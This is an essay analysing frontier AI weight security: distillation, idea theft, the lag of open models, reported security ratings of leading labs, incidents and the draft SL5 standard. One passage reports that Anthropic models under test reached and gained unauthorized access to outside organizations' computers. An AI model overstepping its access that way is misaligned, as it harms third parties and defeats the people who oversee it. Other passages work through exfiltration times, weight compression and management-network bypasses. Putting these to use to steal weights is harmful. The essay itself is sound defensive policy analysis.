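In April 2026 the White House's science office accused foreign companies of distillation on an industrial scale but added that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Defense One, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, is a good test of that claim, since the agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had come out only in June. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that K3 nonetheless beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see.

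K3 did much worse at hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government testing institutes gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best US models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best US models reached step 28.5, though K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

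The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain very little of it. The institutes tested the US models with such filters switched off, so they measured abilities that a distiller could hardly reach. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and Moonshot may have put less work into hacking. Filters also would not hold a rival back for long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an October report on its findings page, *Open-weight models*. The report described Z.AI's GLM-5.3 turning published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

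Distillation also saves less computing power than the benchmark scores suggest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, while a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. So a distilled model still has to be large enough to perform well. It also needs reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on many tasks, because copying answers can't fully replace it.

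Epoch's rough guess is that distillation cuts the computing needed for broadly similar abilities severalfold, which is not enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined. Distillation therefore helps a rival follow closely, but the rival must wait for another developer to produce a model it can copy.

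### Ideas are harder to contain

A rival that knew how the best models are made would not have to wait. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training, such as a better network design, while others improve a model after its main training or make it cheaper to run. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival missing a year's worth of ideas would need almost three times as many chips to get the same result.

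Stolen weights give a thief one model that works immediately. A thief who steals an idea must still train a model, but the idea can improve every model they train afterwards if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it.

An algorithmic secret can be far smaller than a model's weights. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, would have been a very valuable secret if Google's researchers had not published it in 2017. Its central mechanism, called attention, fits into one sentence of fewer than 200 bytes: *For each word, score how relevant every word in the text is to it, turn the scores into shares that add up to one, and blend information from all the words in those proportions.* Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters (Tunguz, 2026) take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, more than ten billion times as much.

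Copying K3's weights off a server would take about 800 years at RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, or 80 years if the thief compressed them tenfold. The sentence would take less than two seconds. Someone could also remember it and mention it in a phone call, which a data cap wouldn't prevent.

A working system takes more than one sentence to describe, and the code for a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines. But 50,000 lines of 40 characters take up only two megabytes, less than a millionth of the size of the weights, and would pass the same cap in five hours. Sometimes the most useful secret is simply which method works at large scale. AI companies spend most of their computing on experiments, many of which fail, so knowing which one succeeded may save a rival months. A developer may have to reveal that much to sell its product. After OpenAI released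 o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies had reasoning models within months.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISLs) against the same five classes of attacker. Each ISL includes the measures for protecting weights at the same level and adds others.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
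| ISL1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of important devices, private AI systems for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing of sensitive research only with teams that need it, encrypted devices, exit procedures for staff |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with access lists, no personal devices for AI research, monitoring for insider threats |
| ISL4 | Routine state operations | Separate encryption for each compartment, shielded and soundproofed rooms, strict rules on travel and remote work |
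| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | Isolated buildings, no one in more than one top compartment, no remote work, living quarters on site |

A company protects its ideas mainly by compartmentalizing them. Researchers have to know an idea to use it, so the company can only limit how many ideas each person knows. The paper lists 44 ways to steal an idea, including six added specifically for ideas, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing out an employee in conversation, and learning from people who have left. The paper's experts thought that several methods, including tricking staff and approaching former employees, were feasible even for amateurs.

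At the top level, these rules interfere with research, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts mostly agreed on this drawback and on the need for strong protection, but disagreed about whether the protection justified the drawback.

Guarding the weights achieves less if ideas leak, but the loss is smaller than it might seem, because someone who steals the weights can skip both the experiments and the final training run. Epoch points out that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so whatever ideas they pick up have not spared them most of the research. Even a company that learned a rival's whole method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would move ahead in that time.

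### How long does a secret keep its value?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can be used to measure how fast abilities spread by all these routes together. Besides Epoch's measurements, *How far behind are open models?* compares models across 17 benchmarks. CAISI has also run tests, as has its British counterpart, UK AISI, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

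| Source | What it compares | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | An index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average since January |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in several fields | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
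| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 at hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public and private benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public ones, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The last row suggests that some of the shorter lags come from developers tuning their models to public tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that K3 scored above Fable 5 on their own benchmarks, yet they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. The practical lag is probably closer to eight months than four.

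It's unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues calculated that open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, but only about five to six months to match the models that began the current era of AI agents. Epoch AI's broader index shows less of a trend. On that index, Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Neither comparison includes models that Chinese companies keep to themselves, so a well-placed rival may be closer than these figures suggest.

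On this evidence, a capability in a publicly sold product stays exclusive for four months to a year. The lead of one or two years that Aschenbrenner hopes for looks too long, even with perfect security. Harjas's case for stopping until the weights are safe is also somewhat weaker, since rivals would soon catch up with most released models anyway.

But open models' lag is measured from release, and a thief could steal a model before then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. Cloutier and colleagues assume a gap of 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos, which they treat as the model preceding Fable. A thief who copied a model at the end of training, four months before its release, would have it eight to 16 months before open models matched it.

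These figures are also backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that the usual measure is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The relevant measure for theft is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level without stealing. The two are about equal while both sides improve at a steady, similar pace. If the leader suddenly speeds up, the follower may need far longer than the historical lag.

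### Does a thief have enough chips?

Running a stolen model takes far less computing than training it. Each processor in Nvidia's GB300 systems has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so ten of them could barely hold a model of K3's size at one byte per parameter. A rack of 72 would leave plenty of room for the model's working memory and can handle many requests at once. Almost any state could get that many chips, so they would hardly be an obstacle for one that wants to break into networks or help weapons designers. UK AISI's simulated network attack used up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which cost about $85 with the Claude Opus models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

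Automated AI research is more demanding. A major state could afford to run the agents, since ten thousand of them using 100 million tokens a day each would cost about $310 million a year at the Opus price. But the agents' ideas would need testing, and experiments already take up most of the computing at AI companies. A thief with a tenth of the developer's chips might get results much more slowly, even with equally good researchers.

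US export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced chips, which limits what a Chinese thief could do with a stolen model. Anthropic argues that a shortage of computing power, rather than talent, holds Chinese developers back, and that they stay close to US developers through distillation and loopholes in the controls. It adds that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips. The controls do not block all access. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had access to GB300 systems. Epoch expects the gap in computing power to narrow little over the next two or three years but is much less sure about later years.

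The same controls make theft more attractive, because a country that can't buy enough chips to train a frontier model gains more by stealing one. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in *The Cipher Brief*, describes how a thief could then distill the stolen model into smaller ones that run on fewer chips. Unlike a customer, the thief could query the model as often as the hardware allowed, with no filters and no risk of a ban.

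### When would theft still change the outcome?

Stealing the weights helps a rival most when it cannot query the model. A developer that builds an automated researcher may well use it internally for months before selling access, or never sell it. Without access, rivals would have no answers to distill, and developers of open models would have only rumors and employee leaks to work from. Someone could still steal the ideas behind the system, but turning them into a working copy would take experiments and a training run, while stolen weights would work almost at once.

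Whether those saved months are decisive depends on how much the model speeds up research. If it triples the pace and a rival needs eight months to build its own, the developer makes two years' worth of ordinary progress in that time. A rival that steals the model at the start gets much of the same acceleration, minus whatever it loses by having too few chips. If the model speeds up research by only a tenth, the theft saves the rival eight months of research at close to the ordinary pace, which matters commercially but probably doesn't settle a contest between states. Epoch judged in April 2026 that the gains from AI in research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

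A stolen copy also goes out of date. MiniMax's quick switch to Anthropic's newest model suggests that rivals highly value continued access. A developer with more chips than the thief and an equally good automated researcher would soon have a better version. A single theft would therefore matter most just before a sharp acceleration in AI progress. Later, a thief would need enough chips to keep pace or renewed access to the developer's systems.

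Keeping a model private prevents rivals from distilling it, but gives a state more reason to try to steal the weights, because theft becomes one of the few quick ways to get the model's abilities. The isolated network that RAND wants at SL5 would suit a private model better than a commercial one, though less so if thousands of the company's own employees use the model every day.

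## How well protected are the leading developers now?

OpenAI and Anthropic do not yet have defenses that would reliably stop a capable state. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that both companies were at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and lone insiders. The newspaper cited security reviews of the companies and took the rating from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters said it could not independently verify the story.

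*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3." Her rating is slightly harsher than that of the unnamed sources. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said in the same article that the companies could do a lot more and should be required to.

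Anthropic disputed the story's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, since much of RAND's benchmark concerns things an outsider can't see, such as how many people can read the weights or how fast data can leave the servers. But an outsider can miss a weakness as easily as a strength, so the lack of access makes the rating less certain without showing that it is too low. Anthropic had also conceded the main point less than four months earlier.

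### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic guards its most capable models with a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which it first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, summarizes the appendix on weights in Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026). According to the post, Anthropic designed the protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It treats both sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel zero-day chains as "out of scope."

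A zero-day chain is a series of unknown flaws that an attacker exploits one after another. The first might give the attacker access to an employee's browser, the second control of the laptop, and the third access to a cloud server that the laptop can reach. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop attackers who can use such chains, and that it was investing heavily in being able to. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness in public, so this admission is better evidence than an anonymous rating. Its claim about other developers is weaker evidence, because Anthropic can't inspect their systems either.

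Despite the similar names, ASL-3 and SL3 are different standards. RAND's third class of attacker includes an insider with legitimate access, while ASL-3 leaves out the insiders who may matter most. Anthropic added this exclusion on May 14, 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, according to the record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Anthropic called the revision minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected at the time that it excluded any employee with access to systems that process the weights, and that outsiders could not tell how many employees that was. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, which is consistent with the rating in the Financial Times.

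The promise to stop corporate spies is also harder to keep than it looks, because Anthropic runs its models in data centers owned by other companies, whose technicians have physical access to the machines. Some of these companies, such as Google, build competing models.

### Ten controls and what they would stop

The risk report lists ten controls on the weights. A criminal gang that tricked an Anthropic engineer into revealing a password would still need the engineer's hardware security key, a small device that confirms each login, and a computer that Anthropic has authorized. Malicious software planted on the engineer's laptop wouldn't run, because the laptop runs only programs on an approved list. Holders of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and the network rejects commands they send from unapproved locations.

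The gang then faces the controls around the weights. A second person has to approve access to the weights. Anthropic divides its network into segments, so that control of one system doesn't give control of the next, and restricts which cloud storage locations people can use. Bandwidth limits slow any copying, and central monitoring is meant to catch unusual behavior.

These measures would be hard for most criminals to defeat. A state with a stock of zero-days has more options because most of the controls depend on software. It might attack the program that checks for the second approval instead of tricking the person who gives it. This is why RAND calls for hardware limits at SL4. Anthropic's public list has no clear counterpart to those limits or to the physically separate setup that SL4 also requires, though the company may have measures it does not disclose.

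Even the controls on the list are hard to judge. A "bandwidth limit," for example, means little without the rate. A thief could copy a model the size of Kimi K3 in about 47 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need 32 days at one megabyte per second. Anthropic also attached caveats to six of the ten controls but redacted the caveats, and the public version doesn't identify the six controls.

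Anthropic gave three reasons to expect weight security to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to attack. Models are improving faster than defenses, and attackers can use models too. And each measure against distillation or anonymous use makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. Spreading capacity across more providers also makes it harder to meet RAND's SL3 benchmark, which calls for keeping the weights in a few centrally managed locations.

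### What intruders have reached

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of the company's technology, including some algorithmic insights, from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, and the weights stayed safe. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach only in July 2024, after people told the New York Times about it.

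In April 2026 a few contractors at companies that label training data gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was then one of its most capable. They exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, the code that identifies a user to the developer's servers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the contractors could use Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology.

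Anthropic says the contractors did not reach the weights or any customer data. They could query the model, so they could have misused it or collected its answers for distillation, but they could not have copied it. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned only through an outside tip. The contractors were able to use a restricted model for two weeks before anyone stopped them, and a professional spy might have gone unnoticed for longer.

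The security firm Hacktron got into OpenAI in July 2026. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes what is probably the same episode, in which someone used Anthropic's model to break into OpenAI's product as part of a bug-hunting program. Companies run such programs to have outsiders report flaws before criminals find them, so this was a security test rather than a theft. The reported target was ChatGPT, and access to the product does not necessarily give access to the model's weights. Still, the intruder was a private firm using Anthropic's model, with far fewer resources than RAND assumes a state would have.

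Attackers have also gone through suppliers. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #71*, hackers stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, a company that collects training data from human experts for OpenAI and Anthropic. The theft was part of a wave of attacks on software used by AI companies, in which hackers also planted back doors on developers' computers. Google's threat intelligence group linked one of the largest of these attacks to North Korea. Mercor held data rather than models, so the thieves got material that helps with training. A back door on an engineer's computer is more worrying for the weights, because an attacker can use it to start working toward them.

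In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models, while being tested without their usual restrictions on hacking, gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a configuration error in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet. No weights left Anthropic, but protecting weights from nation-states depends on this kind of isolation, and the people relying on it here didn't know it was flawed.

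### Has a state already stolen a frontier model?

As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. The two leaks that RAND counted, from Meta and Mistral, apparently came from people who had permission to use the models.

The lack of any publicly known theft by a government is weak evidence of good security. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a government that had stolen one would gain by keeping quiet. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such a theft has happened, and a one-in-ten chance that the public would have learned of it. Hearing of no theft should then lower that estimate only from 50 percent to about 47. The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, but it fits what RAND's national security experts said about how rarely such operations become public.

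MiniMax's rush to distill Anthropic's newest model is slightly better evidence. MiniMax used fraudulent accounts to collect the model's answers, which it would have had little need to do if it already had the weights. This suggests that it did not have them. It is weaker evidence about whether China's intelligence services had them, because those services might not share a stolen model with a commercial developer.

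States now have more reason to try. On December 2, two days before the Financial Times story, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. American officials saw no immediate or widespread danger, according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026). But spy agencies already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and would badly want a way to do so. AI companies that may have one are therefore strong candidates for a top-priority operation.

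### What the companies have promised

The five leading American developers have each published a framework that describes how they will protect weights as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 of which took effect in July 2026. The others are Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. The table lists their 2025 versions.

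| Developer | Protection for the weights | What triggers it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | ASL-3 controls, plus goals in a public roadmap | Models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 | The company, in risk reports; a trust can ask for outside review |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | About SL2 | Serious help with weapons or cyberattacks | Internal review bodies |
| | About SL3 | AI that greatly speeds up AI research | |
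| | About SL4 | AI that can fully automate AI research | |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A list of "High" controls, with no RAND level | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | An internal advisory group, a board committee and outside security auditors |
| | A halt to development until stronger safeguards are specified | "Critical" capability | |
| Meta, February 2025 | Access for a core research team only, with protection against hacking | "High" risk | Company leadership |
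| | A halt to development, with the strongest protection that is feasible and commercially practicable | "Critical" risk | |
| xAI, August 2025 | Enough to stop a motivated attacker who isn't a state | None; xAI says it has this already | Mainly the company |

None of these documents commits its company to SL5. Google DeepMind comes closest to Hobbhahn's condition of SL4 for an automated researcher, but it presents the levels as recommendations and stresses that one company's security achieves much less if others don't follow. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Meta's framework requires protection only where it is commercially practicable, so the company can decline the most expensive measures. Theft isn't an issue for models whose weights Meta publishes.

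Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In March 2025, the company tied its highest threshold for AI research, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, to a security standard meant to stop theft by states. On February 10, 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, but wrote that this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which relies on published goals and regular risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions, and he called flexibility the new version's basic design principle.

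The flexibility matters especially for security. The old policy would have required Anthropic to have state-proof defenses once a model crossed the highest threshold, however long they took to build. A goal in a roadmap has less force, because a company can miss it and carry on. Anthropic could reply that a promise nobody knows how to keep is worth little, and that a company that stopped alone would lose its place to a competitor. Both arguments have some merit, but Anthropic now has no fixed point at which it must be able to stop a state.

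Other changes have made the promises easier to check. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. The trust had not requested a review when Mowshowitz examined the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic has also started two "moonshot" research projects as part of an effort to find unconventional ways to make security much stronger.

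A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it does not set a minimum level of security. It allows fines for false statements.

### Why outsiders can only grade roughly

Assessing a developer's security requires details that would also help attackers. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic redacts the public version partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections. The board, the trust and every full-time employee can read the complete version. A state could learn its contents by recruiting any one of those employees, so the redactions probably hinder independent researchers more than the most capable spies.

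Access to documents would not show whether the defenses work either, since only testers who attack them can find that out. A company may also protect some models better than others, which a single grade would not show. For example, it may keep its newest model on a few closely watched servers and spread an older one across several cloud providers.

"Just below SL3" is vague for the same reason. It might describe a company that has done nearly everything and lacks only regular staff screening, or one whose systems a well-funded criminal gang could breach. The difference matters a lot against terrorists or smaller states, but hardly at all against the top-priority operations of China or Russia. The rating covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI says it can stop non-state attackers, which would put it near SL3 if true.

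### Better than in 2025?

Estimates from 2025 place the leading developers between SL2 and SL3, an apparent rise of half a level or less. Because the grades are so rough, the rise could reflect real progress or just a different group of assessors.

There are signs of improvement. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025, it called its limits on outgoing data preliminary; by August 2026 they were among its ten main controls. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers are also recruiting from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies, and that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes far more staff with experience of state-level hackers than its benchmark for SL3, so these hires address a specific gap. They don't provide the hardware and separate facilities that SL4 also needs.

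Over the same period, the models became far more valuable to thieves. Defenses can improve and still fall behind if attackers gain better tools and stronger motives. Rosen said that adequate security would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow the companies' work.

The present rating is also close to Dean's April 2025 forecast, which put the fictional leading American company in AI 2027 at level 3 in early 2027. Dean's test for reaching a level is stricter, and by that test the real companies are probably somewhat behind the fictional one.

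## What site and network does the top level require?

RAND's benchmark for SL5 lists the measures a developer should have in place, but not in enough detail to design a building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first attempt to provide that detail. Its six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, whose technical group has grown to about 100 people. The acknowledgments include the head of security at OpenAI, his deputy-level counterpart at Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The standard came out in March 2026 as version 0.1, a preliminary draft. The web edition's *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (2026) still listed version 0.1 after an update on June 4.

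The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay keeps the catalog's text and adds to it, so companies that already follow the catalog can quickly see what is new. For example, one NIST control requires organizations to prevent exfiltration but doesn't specify how. The overlay also requires developers to physically limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

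Version 0.1 covers only items with long lead times. The task force allows six months for switching to SL5, so anything that takes longer to get, such as a building, a chip feature or a vetted workforce, must exist before anyone decides to switch. Later versions will add many more controls and build on the rules the Pentagon applies to cloud services that hold secret data.

The design is mainly intended for a developer that is close to fully automating AI research and gains more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Parts of the design make sense only for such a developer.

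### From the fence to the rack

The physical design starts from ICD 705, the US rules for SCIFs. Thiergart and colleagues call the hardened area a Red Zone. Any device with a network path to protected information must be inside one, including a researcher's workstation in a San Francisco office. Areas without such a path are Black Zones, and a facility can contain both.

The outermost layers are a fence and the building's own access controls, which give guards a chance to notice an intruder early. The entrance to the Red Zone is a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, with sensors that detect anyone slipping in behind an authorized person. Inside, the walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier that also keeps conversations from being heard outside. The rules forbid windows unless a safety code requires them. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the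 secrets are in approved locked containers, and within five if they are not. The five-minute rule presumably applies to a data hall, because a running server can't be locked in such a container.

The barrier has to stop leaked signals as well as people. To meet the TEMPEST rules, a developer needs radio shielding around the Red Zone and dedicated equipment that smooths the power supply. Racks that process the weights get their own shielded enclosures. The standard also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones.

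Government agencies have long experience shielding rooms and offices. But a frontier training site takes in hundreds of megawatts of electricity and has to get rid of nearly all of it as heat. Every cable, pipe and duct that carries power in or heat out passes through the barrier, and each opening has to be filtered or sealed. The paper acknowledges that SL5 may need an updated version of ICD 705 and extra rules for AI data centers. It does not settle how much radiation the shielded racks must block or whether several Red Zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression.

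How much of ICD 705 a developer needs depends on which threats it wants to guard against. A company worried only about theft of its weights and encryption keys could adopt fewer of the rules than one that also wants to prevent sabotage, contain a misbehaving model or protect its algorithmic insights. Soundproofing, for example, does little to protect weights, because terabytes of data can't be leaked in conversation, but it helps a great deal to keep eavesdroppers from learning a new training method.

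Inspection may be the weakest point in this part of the design. A government official accredits an ordinary SCIF, whereas under the standard the company's own chief security officer or site manager would accredit the site. This avoids waiting for an agency, but it relies on the company being willing to fail a building it has spent billions on. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question.

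Frequent repairs would also make daily operation awkward. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, reports that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. Under the standard, only people with its highest clearance may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. A site would need enough of these people on every shift to keep up with the repairs.

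### A network inside a network

All work on protected models, from development and training to use inside the company, takes place on the SL5 Network. The network is not connected to outside networks, and no part of it is open to the public. A developer that wants to sell access to a protected model would have to run it elsewhere with weaker defenses, or decide that the model no longer needs SL5.

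This network contains one or more weight enclaves. A weight enclave is a smaller isolated network that holds the weights and every system that reads them directly, including those used for training, answering queries and interpretability. Each enclave must be in a single physical facility. The top level's requirements don't yet specify whether an enclave needs its own building or only a separate room or set of racks.

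Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. A researcher who wanted to see what happens inside a model when it lies would have to write the analysis outside, send it for testing and signing, wait for it to run, and read whatever small result came back. A typo would mean repeating the whole process. Braun expected this kind of friction to slow safety research.

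The rules are looser in the rest of the SL5 Network so that research can continue at a reasonable pace. Experiments designed by AI models can run there on confined machines with few privileges before people have fully reviewed the code. But any experiment that needs the protected weights belongs in the enclave, and those may be the experiments that matter most to a developer trying to improve its best model.

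An air-gapped network still needs data from outside. New material first goes to a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, where software checks it for poisoned training data and for text or code designed to manipulate an AI model. People then review what the software flags, or a sample of it. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available checks are not enough against sophisticated attackers and that fully solving the problem will take research breakthroughs. Their design is therefore much stronger against theft than against the sabotage that worried Braun.

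Parts of the SL5 Network can be in different cities. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw or back door in one doesn't expose the data. Each device needs certification at the third of four US levels. The NSA has a similar "Rule of Two." It also certifies stronger devices, but companies can get those only by working for the government or cooperating with it.

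Even so, the authors are unsure whether any long-distance link can be secure against a major state, and do not allow direct network links between weight enclaves at different sites. Any enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even encrypted traffic to the building next door, must run through hardened conduits with alarms. Ordinary SCIF rules require such conduits only for unencrypted data.

### How long would a copy take?

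If an attacker gets through all of this and controls a machine in the enclave, the remaining obstacle is a hardware limit on how much data can leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains the appeal of this limit. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever method they used. The defender doesn't have to detect the attack or know which software flaw made it possible.

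The time needed for a copy is

T = S / B

where T is the number of days, S is the size of the weights and B is the daily limit on outgoing data. Take a model of 10 terabytes, between three and four times the size of Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter, and assume that each token of text takes up four bytes. If the enclave must send out one billion tokens a day, the limit has to be at least 4 gigabytes. A thief who used all of it would need 10,000 / 4 = 2,500 days, or almost seven years. At 100 billion tokens a day the limit rises to 400 gigabytes, and the copy takes 25 days.

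The thief can shorten this by compressing the weights. Developers often shrink models up to fourfold to run them more cheaply. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a thief could compress them 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, though it demonstrates 16-fold compression on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

| Compression of the weights | Limit of 4 GB a day (1 billion tokens) | Limit of 400 GB a day (100 billion tokens) |
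|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 days | 25 days |
| 4 times | 625 days | 6 days |
| 16 times | 156 days | 38 hours |
| 100 times | 25 days | 6 hours |

The standard leaves each developer to choose a limit that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales," and lists the specific thresholds as an open question. The developer has to decide how long the model must stay secret and estimate how far a thief could compress it. If the model must stay secret for one year and a thief could compress it by a factor of 16, the 10-terabyte model shrinks to 625 gigabytes and the limit is 1.7 gigabytes a day, which nearly matches the 50 gigabytes a month in RAND's SL5 benchmark. If a thief could compress the weights by a factor of 100, RAND's limit would delay the copy by only two months.

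A year might be enough for a commercial model, since open models usually catch up sooner. It looks too short for an automated researcher, because a rival might have no other way to match it and RAND assumes that a top-priority operation can go on for years. The developer can make a thief start over by replacing the model, since half a copy of an outdated model is worth little. But if the new model is an updated version of the same weights, a thief who already has most of the old one may need only the changes.

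The limit must also cover every way out. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wrote with input from 21 experts, lists the main network, the separate network administrators use to manage the machines, and covert channels. The management network is easy to overlook. Guo and Tomlinson describe a small computer on each server's motherboard that lets administrators restart the server, change its settings and update its firmware remotely. This computer works independently of the server's operating system, so an attacker who controls it can bypass much of the software meant to protect the server.

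A network limit doesn't stop a person from carrying out a disk, and a disk that fits in a coat pocket can hold 10 terabytes. The standard requires encrypted disks for transfers too large for the enclave's connection, so a well-designed limit would push a spy service toward recruiting the people who handle those disks.

### Easier for research than for customers

The limit works best when few people need the model's answers. If 1,000 researchers each read 100,000 tokens of output a day, about as much text as a novel, they need 0.4 gigabytes a day in total. At that rate, a thief would take 68 years to copy the uncompressed 10-terabyte model, or more than four years if it were compressed sixteenfold.

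A public service has much less room to limit outbound data. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text a day. A limit high enough to allow that would let an attacker take a one-terabyte model in a day, or the 10-terabyte model in ten. One commenter objected that someone would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours, and the author agreed. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can therefore use only the spare capacity.

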